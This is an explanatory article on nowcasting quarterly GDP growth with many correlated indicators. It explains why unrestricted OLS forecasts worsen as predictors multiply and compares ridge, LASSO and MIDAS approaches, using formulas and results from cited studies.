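# LASSO, ridge and elastic net against unrestricted regression for nowcasting with many correlated indicators

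## The nowcasting regression and its data

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current or just-ended period, made before the statistical office publishes the official number. The usual target is the quarterly growth of gross domestic product (GDP). Central banks and other forecasters build the estimate from indicators that appear earlier, such as business surveys, industrial output, employment and prices. The standard way to combine them is ordinary least squares (OLS), which picks the coefficients that best fit past quarters. OLS works well with a few indicators and a long history, but nowcasters tend to have many correlated indicators and a short history. Ridge regression, the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) and the elastic net are versions of least squares that add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. They fit the past less closely than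 OLS but can predict better. How much better they can predict depends on the data and on the version of OLS they are compared with.

### Late figures and the ragged edge

*Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) reported that the first official GDP figure came out about a month after the end of the quarter in the United States and the United Kingdom, and two to three weeks later than that in the euro area. The gap that a forecaster has to cover can be longer than this publication delay. *Factor-MIDAS for Now- and Forecasting with Ragged-Edge Data* (Marcellino and Schumacher, 2007) gives the example of Germany, where the latest GDP figure available in April is for the fourth quarter of the previous year, so a nowcast of the second quarter reaches two quarters beyond the end of the GDP series.

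The monthly indicators that fill the gap are published with different delays. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, followed about 200 US series published in 35 releases a month. A survey usually covers the month in which it appears, while industrial production covers the month before. An early indicator can therefore improve the nowcast more than a later one that measures GDP more directly. In their test on the years 1995 to 2004, a block of releases made up mostly of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's business survey improved the nowcast a great deal. Industrial production, which measures part of GDP, came later and brought no further improvement.

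The different delays leave a dataset with an uneven end, which economists call the ragged edge. When Marcellino and Schumacher downloaded their German data in early December 2006, interest rates ran to November but industrial production stopped at September. A regression needs a number in every cell. The simplest remedy is to shift each series forward until its latest available value sits in the current month:

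x̃(i, T) = x(i, T − dᵢ)

Here T is the current month and dᵢ is the publication delay of series i in months. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) treated 83 Dutch indicators this way. The money supply measure M1 has a two-month delay, so a nowcast made in May uses the March figure. The same shift applies to every past quarter in the estimation sample, so that the coefficients describe the relation between growth and the data a forecaster would have had at the time.

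The shift pairs the March value of one series with the May value of another, so the correlations among the columns depend partly on the release calendar. Marcellino and Schumacher warn that these correlations change if an agency changes its release dates or the forecaster re-estimates the model in the middle of a month. Kant and colleagues tried forecasting the missing months of each series separately instead, and found that this took much more computing and made the nowcasts no more precise.

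### From months to columns

With the edge repaired, the regression of quarterly growth on monthly lags is

y(t) = a + Σₖ Σⱼ b(k, j) · x(k, m(t) − dₖ − j) + u(t)

where y(t) is GDP growth in quarter t, m(t) is the month in which the forecaster makes the nowcast, k runs over the indicators, j runs over the monthly lags from 0 upwards, and u(t) is the error. Each quarter supplies one row of data. Each combination of indicator and lag supplies one column. The table below shows the layout for two indicators with three lags each, when the forecaster works in the middle month of the quarter.

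| Target quarter | Survey, latest | Survey, 1 month earlier | Survey, 2 months earlier | M1, latest | M1, 1 month earlier | M1, 2 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q4 | Nov | Oct | Sep | Sep | Aug | Jul |
| 2026 Q1 | Feb | Jan | Dec | Dec | Nov | Oct |
| 2026 Q2 | May | Apr | Mar | Mar | Feb | Jan |

Each column contains every third value of a monthly series. Econometricians call this skip-sampling, or blocking when they treat the columns as separate quarterly series. A month later the available data have changed, so the forecaster estimates a new regression with new coefficients.

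Averaging the three months of each quarter would reduce the number of columns, but equal weights are often wrong. Bańbura and colleagues approximate quarterly GDP growth as a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates, with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. For the second quarter, April's growth rate counts three times as much as June's, and the rates for February and March also count, although those months lie in the previous quarter. An indicator that moves with monthly output therefore needs several lags with unequal coefficients.

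In *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2021) use 35 monthly indicators, each with four quarters of lags. With 12 monthly lags per indicator, the regression has 420 coefficients, before counting the intercept and any lags of GDP. When they wrote, fewer than 300 quarters of post-war US growth data were available. Counting from 1947, the total had reached about 318 by late 2026, and it will not pass 420 until the 2050s.

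The shortage of observations is worse in other studies. Marcellino and Schumacher's German sample has 111 monthly indicators and 59 quarters of GDP. In the Dutch study, three columns for each of the 83 indicators already make 249, and the first nowcast, for the start of 1992, used at most 24 quarters of data.

### OLS and collinearity

OLS chooses the intercept and coefficients that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the squared gap between actual and fitted growth, summed over past quarters. If X is the table of regressors and y the column of growth rates, the solution is b̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. With more coefficients than quarters, the inverse does not exist and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past data perfectly. OLS forecasts deteriorate well before that point.

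Before estimation, forecasters usually turn trending series into growth rates or differences, then standardise them by subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardisation doesn't change OLS predictions, since changing a column's units only rescales its coefficient. But it matters a good deal when the regression penalises large coefficients, because a series recorded in thousands instead of millions has a coefficient a thousand times smaller and would escape almost all of the penalty. Kant and colleagues recompute the means and standard deviations as their sample grows, so that they contain no information from the future.

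The regression is difficult because of both the number of columns and collinearity, a correlation among predictors so strong that their separate effects are barely distinguishable in the data. Most sectors of an economy rise and fall together over the business cycle, and neighbouring months of one series are often similar.

Suppose that two standardised indicators have been almost identical in every past quarter. Coefficients of 1 and 0 then fit about as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or as 3 and −2. If the first indicator rises by one unit in the new quarter while the second does not change, these three sets of coefficients predict extra growth of 1, 0.5 and 3. The past data give almost no reason to prefer one set over the others, and the OLS estimates will be whichever set happens to fit the noise best.

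Collinearity also affects how much information a new release adds. Giannone and colleagues consider the extreme case of two perfectly collinear blocks of data, where either block alone would give the same nowcast, so the one released second adds nothing.

### MIDAS and U-MIDAS

One way to save coefficients is to make the lag weights of each indicator follow a smooth curve. This is MIDAS, or mixed data sampling. Its common form uses exponential Almon weights:

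b(j) = β · exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²) / Σᵢ exp(θ₁i + θ₂i²)

The number β sets the overall effect of the indicator, and θ₁ and θ₂ set the shape of the curve. Three parameters thus replace twelve, and 35 indicators need 105 instead of 420. In exchange the forecaster gives up OLS for nonlinear least squares, and accepts an error if the true weights do not follow the curve. (Polynomial weights avoid the nonlinear step, and combine more easily with a penalty.)

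U-MIDAS, short for unrestricted MIDAS, drops the curve and gives every monthly lag its own coefficient, as in the regression in the table above. In *U-MIDAS*, Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011) compared the two methods by simulation, estimating on samples that began at 100 quarters and scoring 50 further quarters. When the indicator was monthly and the series were highly persistent, U-MIDAS had a mean squared error 8 to 9 percent below that of MIDAS. With little persistence, the two were about equal. With daily data, which allow far more lags, and high persistence, U-MIDAS did 22 to 24 percent worse. On actual GDP growth in the United States and the euro area, the ranking depended on the indicator and the period.

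These simulations used a single indicator and limited its lags with an information criterion. They are good evidence that leaving monthly lag coefficients unrestricted does little harm when indicators are used one at a time. That finding does not carry over to 35 indicators at once, where there are more free coefficients than quarters of data.

### The dynamic factor model

The dynamic factor model, which central banks have used most for this problem, exploits the collinearity among indicators. It treats each indicator as the sum of a part driven by a few common factors and a part specific to that series: x(t) = ΛF(t) + e(t), where Λ holds the weights that link each series to the factors, and the factors follow an autoregression, F(t) = ΦF(t − 1) + v(t). The Kalman filter, a recursive method for estimating unobserved quantities, computes the factors from whatever data have arrived, so the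 series don't have to be shifted to handle the ragged edge. A regression of GDP growth on the estimated factors then gives the nowcast. Giannone and colleagues condensed about 200 series into two factors. Researchers are still developing the model. García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026), in *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, tested 16 variants on 25 US series for the quarters from 2015 to 2024 and found that letting indicators respond to the lagged as well as the current factor cut squared-error loss by 16.8 percent on average.

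### Scoring a nowcast

When a model has many indicators, a good fit to past quarters is weak evidence that it nowcasts well, so researchers judge models on quarters that the estimation did not use. They estimate the model on data up to some date, nowcast the next quarter, record the error, move forward one quarter and repeat. An expanding window keeps all earlier quarters in the estimation sample, while a rolling window drops the oldest quarter each time it adds a new one. A rolling window adapts faster if the economy has changed, but it discards observations, which are scarce in this setting. Kant and colleagues use an expanding window and evaluate nowcasts for 108 quarters, from 1992 to 2018.

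Ideally, each nowcast would use the true data vintage, the dataset as it stood on the day of the nowcast. Complete vintages rarely exist for large panels, so most studies work in pseudo-real time. They take one recent dataset, count the months missing at the end of each series, and impose the same gaps at every earlier date. This reproduces the publication delays but not the revisions, because the older figures have already been revised.

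Kant and colleagues concede that using revised data may overstate accuracy, though they expect revision errors largely to cancel in methods that extract factors or pool many indicators. Giannone and colleagues found much the same results when they replaced revised GDP with the first available figures. The cancellation argument is weaker for a LASSO that selects only a few series, because there are few other revisions to offset an error in one of them.

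The usual score is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), and most papers report it relative to a benchmark:

relative RMSFE = √(mean of squared errors, model) / √(mean of squared errors, benchmark)

A relative RMSFE below 1 means the model beats the benchmark. Some researchers, including Giannone and colleagues, report the ratio of mean squared errors instead, which makes gains look larger. For example, a mean squared error ratio of 0.80 is equivalent to a relative RMSFE of 0.89.

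Two common benchmarks are the historical mean, which predicts that growth will equal its average so far, and an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values. Neither is easy to beat. In the Dutch data, the autoregression's RMSFE was between 0.96 and 1.04 times that of the historical mean, depending on the horizon. In the US test of Giannone and colleagues, a constant-growth forecast beat the factor model throughout the first month of the quarter and fell behind only when the employment report came out in the second month.

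A few quarters can largely determine an average over many. The historical mean, used as the benchmark, had an RMSFE for Dutch growth of 0.67 percentage points over the whole period, but about 1.35 points in the 12 quarters of the financial crisis. Those quarters are a ninth of the sample and account for roughly 45 percent of the benchmark's total squared error. A model that did well in 2008 and 2009 can therefore have a low relative RMSFE over the whole period without improving on the benchmark in ordinary times.

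The Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether a difference in accuracy between two models could be due to chance. Its statistic is the average quarterly difference between the models' squared errors, divided by the standard error of that average. A value far from zero is evidence against equal accuracy. Kant and colleagues advise caution with their own results because an expanding window may violate the test's assumptions. They treat significance as a sign of better performance but do not rely on the exact significance level.

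### Three rivals called unrestricted

A claim that a penalised regression beats "unrestricted" regression can refer to any of three opponents, and they differ greatly in strength.

OLS on all the data estimates an unrestricted coefficient for every available indicator and lag. With 420 columns and about 300 quarters, it has no unique solution. With somewhat fewer columns, it is still the weakest of the three, so beating it is little evidence that a penalty works well.

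Policy institutions long relied on OLS with a few hand-picked indicators. In the traditional form, the bridge equation, the forecaster fills in the missing months of one or a few monthly series with simple time-series forecasts, averages the series to quarterly frequency, and regresses GDP growth on the averages. U-MIDAS with a single indicator is another regression of this kind. These regressions have few coefficients to estimate because the forecaster has set all the others to zero by judgement. Comparing them with penalised regressions is fair only if the forecaster chose the indicators without hindsight, since someone choosing in 2026 knows which ones tracked the last recession.

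OLS on extracted factors leaves the regression unrestricted but has only one or two regressors, which summarise the whole panel. Marcellino and Schumacher show that such a small regression can nowcast well. They scored nowcasts of German growth for 32 quarters and divided the mean squared error by the variance of growth. With one factor, no further lags and OLS, the ratio was 0.58 for nowcasts made in the third month of the quarter. When they let an information criterion add unrestricted lags of the factor, the ratio rose to 0.92.

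## Why unrestricted regression fails as predictors multiply

Adding lags to an OLS regression never worsens its fit to past quarters, yet unrestricted lags of the factor made Marcellino and Schumacher's German nowcasts much less accurate. OLS estimates every added coefficient from the same short history, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the forecast. Under fairly simple assumptions, an exact formula gives the resulting loss of accuracy.

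### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that growth follows y = x′b + u, where x holds the p predictors, b holds their true coefficients, and u is noise with variance σ² that no model could predict. A forecaster estimates coefficients b̂ from T past quarters and predicts x′b̂ for a new one. Averaged over the samples that history might have produced, the squared forecast error has three parts:

expected squared error = σ² + squared bias + estimation variance

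The bias is the gap between the average forecast across samples and the true x′b. The estimation variance measures how far the forecast from any one sample strays from that average. The two together are the excess forecast error. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write them as

squared bias = (E[b̂] − b)′ Σ (E[b̂] − b)

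estimation variance = tr[Cov(b̂) Σ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The presence of Σ means that a mistake in the coefficients costs little if it concerns a combination of predictors that hardly ever moves.

Forecasting with the historical mean is equivalent to setting every predictor's coefficient to zero. This forecast has almost no estimation variance, but its squared bias reflects all the predictable variation in growth. OLS on all the relevant predictors has no bias, so its excess error is entirely estimation variance. Penalised regressions lie between these two.

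### The error of OLS

The OLS estimate misses the true coefficients by (X′X)⁻¹X′u. For a given table of regressors X, the covariance of this miss is σ²(X′X)⁻¹, and the estimation variance of the forecast is σ² tr[(X′X)⁻¹Σ]. If the predictors are Gaussian and the quarters are independent of each other, the average of (X′X)⁻¹ over samples is Σ⁻¹/(T − p − 1). Then Σ⁻¹ and Σ cancel, leaving an identity matrix whose trace is p:

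excess forecast error of OLS = σ² · p / (T − p − 1)

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this result to Leo Breiman and David Freedman, who published it in 1983. It holds for p up to T − 2. When p is T − 1 or T, the expected error is infinite. The formula ignores the intercept, and estimating it adds about 1 percent to the squared error when T is 100.

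The table applies the formula to 100 quarters of data. Its second column gives the average squared residual in the estimation sample, which is σ²(T − p)/T.

| Predictors (p) | Squared residual in the sample | Excess forecast error | Share of growth variance the predictors must explain for OLS to beat the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95σ² | 0.05σ² | 5% |
| 20 | 0.80σ² | 0.25σ² | 20% |
| 50 | 0.50σ² | 1.02σ² | 51% |
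| 90 | 0.10σ² | 10σ² | 91% |

Adding predictors steadily improves the regression's fit but worsens its forecasts. With 90 predictors, the regression appears to have removed nine tenths of the noise, but the expected squared error of its forecasts is 11 times the noise variance (11σ²).

Estimating the coefficients of 50 predictors from 100 quarters of data adds about σ² to the expected squared forecast error, twice the 0.5σ² that p/T alone would imply. The extra error arises because, in a sample this short, some weighted combinations of the predictors will by chance have barely varied, so OLS estimates their effects very badly. In the next quarter those combinations vary as much as they normally do, and the bad estimates affect the forecast in full.

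The last column compares OLS with the historical mean. Write S for the variance of the predictable part of growth. The mean has an excess error of S, so OLS beats it only if S is larger than σ²p/(T − p − 1). In terms of the share of growth variance that the predictors explain, the condition is

S / (S + σ²) > p / (T − 1)

With 50 predictors and 100 quarters, the right-hand side is 50/99, so the true relationship must explain about half the variance of growth for OLS to forecast better than the mean. Few sets of nowcasting indicators explain that much. Marcellino and Schumacher's one-factor nowcast left an error equal to 58 percent of the variance of German growth. If 42 percent is the most that a set of indicators can explain, OLS on 100 quarters forecasts worse than the mean once it has 42 predictors.

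A simulation by Wasserbacher and Spindler (2021), in *Machine Learning for Financial Forecasting, Planning and Analysis*, comes close to the worst case. They generated 60 months of artificial sales data, estimated on the first 48 and held out the last 12. There were 41 predictors, of which only two affected sales, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2. They compared OLS on all 41 with post-LASSO, which uses the LASSO to choose predictors and then re-estimates their coefficients by OLS. These are the root mean squared errors, averaged over 1,000 runs:

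| Method | 48 months used for estimation | 12 held-out months |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.738 | 5.321 |
| Post-LASSO | 1.991 | 2.162 |

OLS fit far better than the alternatives in the estimation sample but forecast far worse outside it. The formula predicts this quite well. With T = 48 and p = 41, the expected squared error is 4 × (1 + 41/6), whose root is 5.6. (The average of the root errors is somewhat lower than the root of the average squared error.) Forecasting average sales every month would have produced an error of about 2.6, so the OLS error was about twice as large as the error from using no predictors. Post-LASSO kept 1.2 predictors on average, and its error was close to the minimum of 2. The design favored post-LASSO, because 39 of the 41 true coefficients were exactly zero and the observations were independent draws with no trend or serial correlation. The OLS result doesn't depend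 on those zeros, because the true coefficients, b, don't appear in the formula.

### What one more predictor has to contribute

A forecaster who leaves out relevant predictors avoids their estimation cost but loses their information. In the setting of Belkin and colleagues, where all predictors are independent of each other, the part of growth driven by the omitted ones acts as extra noise:

expected squared error = (omitted signal + σ²) · (T − 1) / (T − p − 1)

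Adding a predictor to the p already included improves the nowcast only if it removes more than a share 1/(T − p − 1) of the variance still unexplained. With 100 quarters of data (T = 100), the sixth predictor has to remove about 1.1 percent, the fifty-first 2 percent, and the ninety-first 11 percent. Forecasters tend to include the best predictors first, so later ones usually contribute less and are less likely to meet this rising requirement.

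Forecast accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the forecaster can rank the predictors in advance. Belkin and colleagues consider a case with 40 observations and 100 possible predictors, where the signal has variance 1 and the noise variance 0.04. If the importance of the predictors declines with the square of their rank and the forecaster knows the ranking, the best choice by their formula is the top 14, with an expected squared error of 0.12. If the forecaster picks at random, using no predictors gives an error of 1.04, and every addition up to 38 predictors makes the forecast worse.

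A bridge equation with a few hand-picked indicators can forecast very well, although a forecaster who picks them with hindsight is in effect using a known ranking of the indicators.

### Collinearity

The excess error of an OLS forecast is the same whether the predictors are independent or almost identical, because Σ cancelled out of the derivation above. Collinearity therefore does not explain why large OLS regressions forecast poorly. Hastie and colleagues give a large-sample version of this result that does not require Gaussian predictors. As T and p grow with p/T approaching some γ below 1, the excess error approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ), whatever the correlations, as long as no combination of predictors loses nearly all its variance.

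If two standardised indicators, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each OLS coefficient is about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The forecast is no worse, because the errors in the two coefficients offset each other. Any linear forecast from x₁ and x₂ can be rewritten as a forecast from their sum and their difference. The sum has a variance of 3.98, so OLS estimates its coefficient precisely. The difference has a variance of only 0.02, so its coefficient is very imprecise, but that coefficient multiplies a number close to zero because the difference will be small in the next quarter too. The sum and the difference each add about σ²/T to the forecast error variance.

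All this depends on the new quarter having the same correlations as the old ones. Suppose that it does not, and write Σ* for the covariance matrix that now applies. The cancellation fails, and the estimation variance becomes

σ² · tr(Σ⁻¹Σ*) / (T − p − 1)

If the correlation between the two indicators drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the variance of their difference rises from 0.02 to 1. With 100 quarters of data, the excess error rises about 25-fold, from 0.02σ² to 0.52σ², even though the true coefficients have not changed. A crisis can cause such a drop. If a lockdown closes restaurants while factories keep running, services employment and industrial output stop moving together after decades of doing so, and the forecast then depends on a coefficient that the past data never determined. A change in release dates has the same effect on a smaller scale.

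Collinearity also affects how much a penalty can reduce forecast error. In the example, setting the coefficient on the difference to zero removes an estimation variance of about σ²/T, or 0.01σ², and adds a squared bias of 0.02 times the square of the true coefficient. This lowers the expected squared error whenever the true coefficient is smaller than about 0.7σ. Setting the coefficient on the sum to zero lowers the error only if its true value is below about 0.05σ. Shrinking combinations of predictors that vary little therefore adds little bias, and ridge regression shrinks these combinations most. A panel of 400 columns that mostly follow the business cycle has a few combinations with large variance and hundreds with very little. OLS incurs the full estimation variance for every combination, whereas a penalised regression can avoid most of it while adding little bias.

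Collinearity thus increases penalised regression's advantage over OLS mainly by improving the penalised forecast. But if the correlation falls to 0.5 in a crisis, the bias from dropping the difference also becomes 50 times as large, so the penalised forecast remains safer only if the true coefficient on the difference is small.

### More predictors than quarters

When the number of predictors p exceeds the number of observations T, OLS has no unique solution, so software that returns one needs a rule for choosing among the perfect fits. A common rule is to choose the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Hastie and colleagues call this "ridgeless" least squares because ridge regression converges to it as the penalty parameter λ approaches zero.

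Minimum-norm forecasts can improve as the number of predictors grows further. For independent Gaussian predictors that include all the relevant ones, Belkin and colleagues derive, for p of at least T + 2,

excess forecast error = S · (1 − T/p) + σ² · T / (p − T − 1)

The first term is squared bias. T quarters of data can identify coefficients along only T of the p possible directions, and the minimum-norm rule sets the rest to zero, so the bias grows with p. The second term is estimation variance, which falls as p grows. With more columns, the regression can fit the same past growth rates using many small coefficients, which pass on less of the noise. As p increases, the total error rises to infinity around p = T and then falls, a pattern machine learning researchers call double descent.

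Once predictors outnumber observations, the error of minimum-norm OLS falls from infinity as more are added, but it can remain higher than that of the historical mean. With 300 quarters of data and equal signal and noise variance, the historical mean has an excess error of 1σ². Minimum-norm OLS has an excess error of 33σ² with 310 predictors, 2.8σ² with 420 and 1.08σ² with 1,200, approaching the historical mean's error but always staying above it. With 420 predictors, the number that a regression on Babii and colleagues' indicators would require, the predictors would have to explain about 78 percent of the variance of growth for minimum-norm OLS to do better than the mean.

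Macroeconomic indicators are correlated, and a second case in Hastie and colleagues resembles them more closely. It has the structure of the dynamic factor model, with an outcome that depends only on the factors. Each added column is another noisy measurement of the same factors, so the regression on all the columns gets closer to a regression on the factors themselves. For natural choices of the parameters, the error keeps falling beyond p = T and is lowest when p is far larger than T, where the best λ is zero.

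This result is less encouraging for nowcasting because it concerns ratios of p to T much larger than those of most macroeconomic panels. With 420 columns and 318 quarters, the ratio is 1.3, which is still near the peak. Hastie and colleagues also plot an example with no noise in the outcome, whereas GDP growth is quite noisy. Adding lags of an indicator already in the panel provides less information than adding a new indicator. When the predictors are independent, ridge regression with the best λ predicts better than minimum-norm OLS at every ratio of p to T. Favouring small coefficients is itself a restriction, so good predictions from minimum-norm OLS would be little evidence for leaving coefficients unrestricted.

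### LASSO against MIDAS on US growth

Han and Tsay (2020), in *High-Dimensional Linear Regression for Dependent Data with Applications to Nowcasting*, made the comparison with real data. They predicted quarterly US GDP growth from nine indicators. Five were monthly: unemployment, payrolls, industrial production, consumer prices and a corporate bond yield. The other four were daily: two interest rates and two stock indices, the NASDAQ Composite and the Wilshire 5000. The data began in 1980, and the test covered the 16 quarters from the second quarter of 2013 to the first quarter of 2017. Their LASSO chose its penalty with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for each coefficient it uses. The rival MIDAS regressions put no penalty on the size of the coefficients. (MIDAS does restrict the lag weights of each indicator, so these rivals were unrestricted only across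 indicators.)

The table gives the RMSFE of the nowcasts in percentage points of quarterly growth. The autoregression uses no indicators, so its error is the same in both columns.

| Model | One month of data from the quarter | Two months of data from the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, OLS | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| LASSO, all nine indicators | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| MIDAS, all nine indicators | 0.65 | 0.64 |
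| MIDAS, without the stock indices | 0.41 | 0.40 |

With all nine indicators, the LASSO's error was almost 40 percent lower than that of MIDAS. Most of that gap came from the two stock indices. When Han and Tsay removed them, the error of MIDAS was within about 4 percent of the LASSO's, and both models were only slightly better than an autoregression. The LASSO's main advantage in this test was that researchers didn't have to know beforehand which indicators to leave out.

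Estimation variance probably explains only part of the MIDAS failure. If each of the nine indicators took three parameters, or 27 in total, the OLS formula with about 130 quarters would imply an RMSFE some 12 percent above the noise level, far short of the gap in the table. Han and Tsay mention another cause, the sensitivity of MIDAS to its weighting scheme and to the starting values of the numerical search. Their other exercise, which did not separate the months of the quarter, also points to instability. Even MIDAS without stock indices had an RMSFE of 0.99 in that exercise, against 0.35 for the LASSO. The median absolute errors were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.23, so a few very large misses must have produced most of the difference in RMSFE. The test period of sixteen quarters, none in a recession, is too short to settle how large the LASSO's advantage is, and later forecasting contests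 used longer ones.

### When OLS is the right choice

If OLS includes the relevant predictors, a penalised version of the same regression can at best remove the excess error, so the formula for that error also gives the maximum gain from a penalty. With five predictors and 300 quarters, the excess is 0.017σ², so even a perfect penalty would lower the RMSFE by less than 1 percent. The limit is about 2.5 percent with five predictors and 100 quarters, and about 30 percent with 50 predictors and 100 quarters. A forecaster with a handful of indicators and a long history therefore has little reason to give up the simplicity of OLS.

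Strong signals also favour OLS. The estimation variance depends on σ², not on the size of the true coefficients, while the shrinkage bias grows with their square. If a few indicators have large and stable effects, a penalty strong enough to reduce the variance noticeably will also distort the estimates of those effects. All of this assumes that the relationship is stable over time. A sample that is long only because it includes periods when the economy was structured differently contains less information than its length suggests.

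One indicator with a few monthly lags is the clearest case for OLS, and it is the case that Foroni and colleagues make for U-MIDAS. The smooth MIDAS curve is a special case of free lag coefficients, so dropping it cannot introduce bias. Its only possible benefit is a lower estimation variance, and with monthly data there is not much variance to save. In their simulations, lags could reach back one and a half quarters. For a monthly indicator that means about five lag coefficients, and together with one lag of growth the OLS formula puts their cost at roughly 0.06σ² for 100 quarters. For a daily indicator the same span allows 91 lag coefficients, and estimating all of them would cost about 13σ². (Both figures are approximate, since the simulated quarters were not independent.)

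Foroni and colleagues avoided that extreme by letting the BIC choose the number of lags. With highly persistent series and weekly indicators, U-MIDAS still had a mean squared error 7 to 9 percent above that of MIDAS. To check whether the BIC had cut too many useful lags, they repeated the test with the Akaike information criterion, which allows more. For daily data, the disadvantage of U-MIDAS grew from 22–24 percent to 30–32 percent, which suggests that estimation variance was the main problem there. For monthly data, changing the criterion made almost no difference, and U-MIDAS still had the lower error.

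The monthly result also held when they generated the data from a MIDAS model, where the lag coefficients follow the smooth curve exactly. Their MIDAS regression also included a restriction linking the indicator's lags to the lag of growth. U-MIDAS dropped both restrictions at once, so part of its advantage in the main simulations may come from dropping this second one. Even so, for a single monthly indicator, OLS can estimate the lag coefficients freely with little loss of accuracy.

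## Ridge regression

Free coefficients suit a single monthly indicator but become expensive in a large panel. Ridge regression keeps every indicator and lag and adds a charge for the size of the coefficients. It minimises

RSS/T + λ Σ b²

where T is the number of quarters and λ, the penalty parameter, sets the strength of the charge. The predictors are standardised and growth is measured from its mean, so the intercept drops out and carries no charge. The solution is

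b̂(λ) = (X′X/T + λI)⁻¹ X′y/T

where I is the identity matrix. As λ approaches zero the coefficients approach those of OLS, and as λ grows they all approach zero, which leaves the historical mean as the forecast.

The added λI makes the matrix invertible however many predictors there are. Running OLS on a dataset with one artificial row added per predictor gives the same estimates as ridge, as Gao and Tsay (2024) explain in *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*. Each artificial row has √(Tλ) in its predictor's column and zeros everywhere else, including for growth. With 420 predictors and 300 quarters, the dataset then has 720 rows, enough for a unique solution.

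Some authors and software packages penalise RSS without dividing it by T, in which case their penalty parameter equals Tλ.

### Shrinkage by principal component

The penalty's effect on a forecast is easier to see in terms of the predictors' principal components, which are weighted sums of the predictors that are uncorrelated with one another in the sample. The first component has the largest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to one, and each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components. In matrix form, X′X/T = VDV′. Component i is zᵢ = vᵢ′x, where vᵢ is the i-th column of V. Its variance dᵢ is the i-th diagonal element of D.

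Let aᵢ be the true coefficient on component i and âᵢ its OLS estimate. The change of variables leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged. Because the components are uncorrelated, the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each one, which is to choose the a that minimises

dᵢ(a − âᵢ)² + λa²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ridge coefficient = âᵢ · dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ)

Ridge multiplies the OLS coefficient on each principal component of the indicators by a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier is close to 1 for components whose variance is far above the penalty λ and close to 0 for components whose variance is far below it.

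The cost and the benefit follow directly. The OLS coefficient on component i has variance σ²/(T dᵢ), and in the forecast its error multiplies a variable with variance dᵢ. The component's contribution to the excess forecast error is the sum of

squared bias = dᵢ aᵢ² · (λ/(dᵢ + λ))²

estimation variance = (σ²/T) · (dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ))²

These formulas use Kakade's simplification, in *Ridge Regression; Dimensionality Reduction; and Feature Selection*, that the past predictors are fixed and the new quarter's predictors have the same covariances. The excess error of OLS is then σ²p/T, slightly below the σ²p/(T − p − 1) that applies when the predictors are random.

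### A worked example

Suppose a regression has two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.95, 60 quarters of data, noise variance σ² = 1, and true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the predictors, each divided by √2. The first has a variance of 1.95 and a true coefficient of 0.57, and the second has a variance of 0.05 and a true coefficient of 0.14.

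| | OLS | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: multiplier | 1 | 0.975 | 0.796 |
| Sum: estimation variance | 0.0167 | 0.0158 | 0.0106 |
| Sum: squared bias | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0260 |
| Difference: multiplier | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Difference: estimation variance | 0.0167 | 0.0042 | 0.0001 |
| Difference: squared bias | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| Excess forecast error | 0.0333 | 0.0207 | 0.0375 |

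A ridge penalty of 0.05 cuts the excess error by 38 percent. Almost all of the gain comes from halving the coefficient on the difference between the two predictors, which removes three quarters of that coefficient's estimation variance and adds almost no bias. Ridge pulls the coefficients of similar predictors towards each other, so the average coefficients on the original predictors are 0.44 and 0.34 instead of 0.5 and 0.3.

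At λ = 0.5, the difference contributes even less, but ridge also shrinks the coefficient on the sum, which carries nearly all the signal, by a fifth. The resulting bias adds more error than the penalty removes. The best λ in this example is about 0.11, with an excess error of 0.0188, and ridge does worse than OLS once λ exceeds about 0.44.

With only two predictors the gain is small once the noise is included: at λ = 0.05 the RMSFE falls by 0.6 percent.

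### How much shrinkage is safe

*Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) is the classic account of the method. Hoerl and Kennard had seen least squares produce coefficients that made no physical sense when the inputs of a process were correlated. They proved that some positive λ always gives the coefficients a lower mean squared error than OLS does. When λ rises slightly above zero, the variance of the coefficients falls at once, while the squared bias, which depends on λ², hardly changes. In the notation used above, any λ up to σ²/(T a²) is certain to lower the mean squared error, where a is the largest component coefficient in absolute value. In the example, that limit is 0.052.

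This doesn't contradict the Gauss–Markov theorem, as Statlect's *Ridge regression* points out. That theorem makes OLS the best of the unbiased linear estimators, and ridge is biased.

The result guarantees that a good penalty exists but does not give its value, because the limit depends on the unknown coefficients. Although the result concerns error in the coefficients, a penalty below the limit also improves the forecast, because each component's contribution to the excess error falls until λ reaches σ²/(T aᵢ²). Above the limit, better coefficient estimates can come with a much worse forecast. In the example, the summed mean squared error of the two coefficients is 0.342 for OLS, 0.097 at λ = 0.05 and 0.038 at λ = 0.5, yet the forecast is worst at λ = 0.5. A nowcaster should therefore choose λ by forecast error, not by how stable or plausible the coefficients look.

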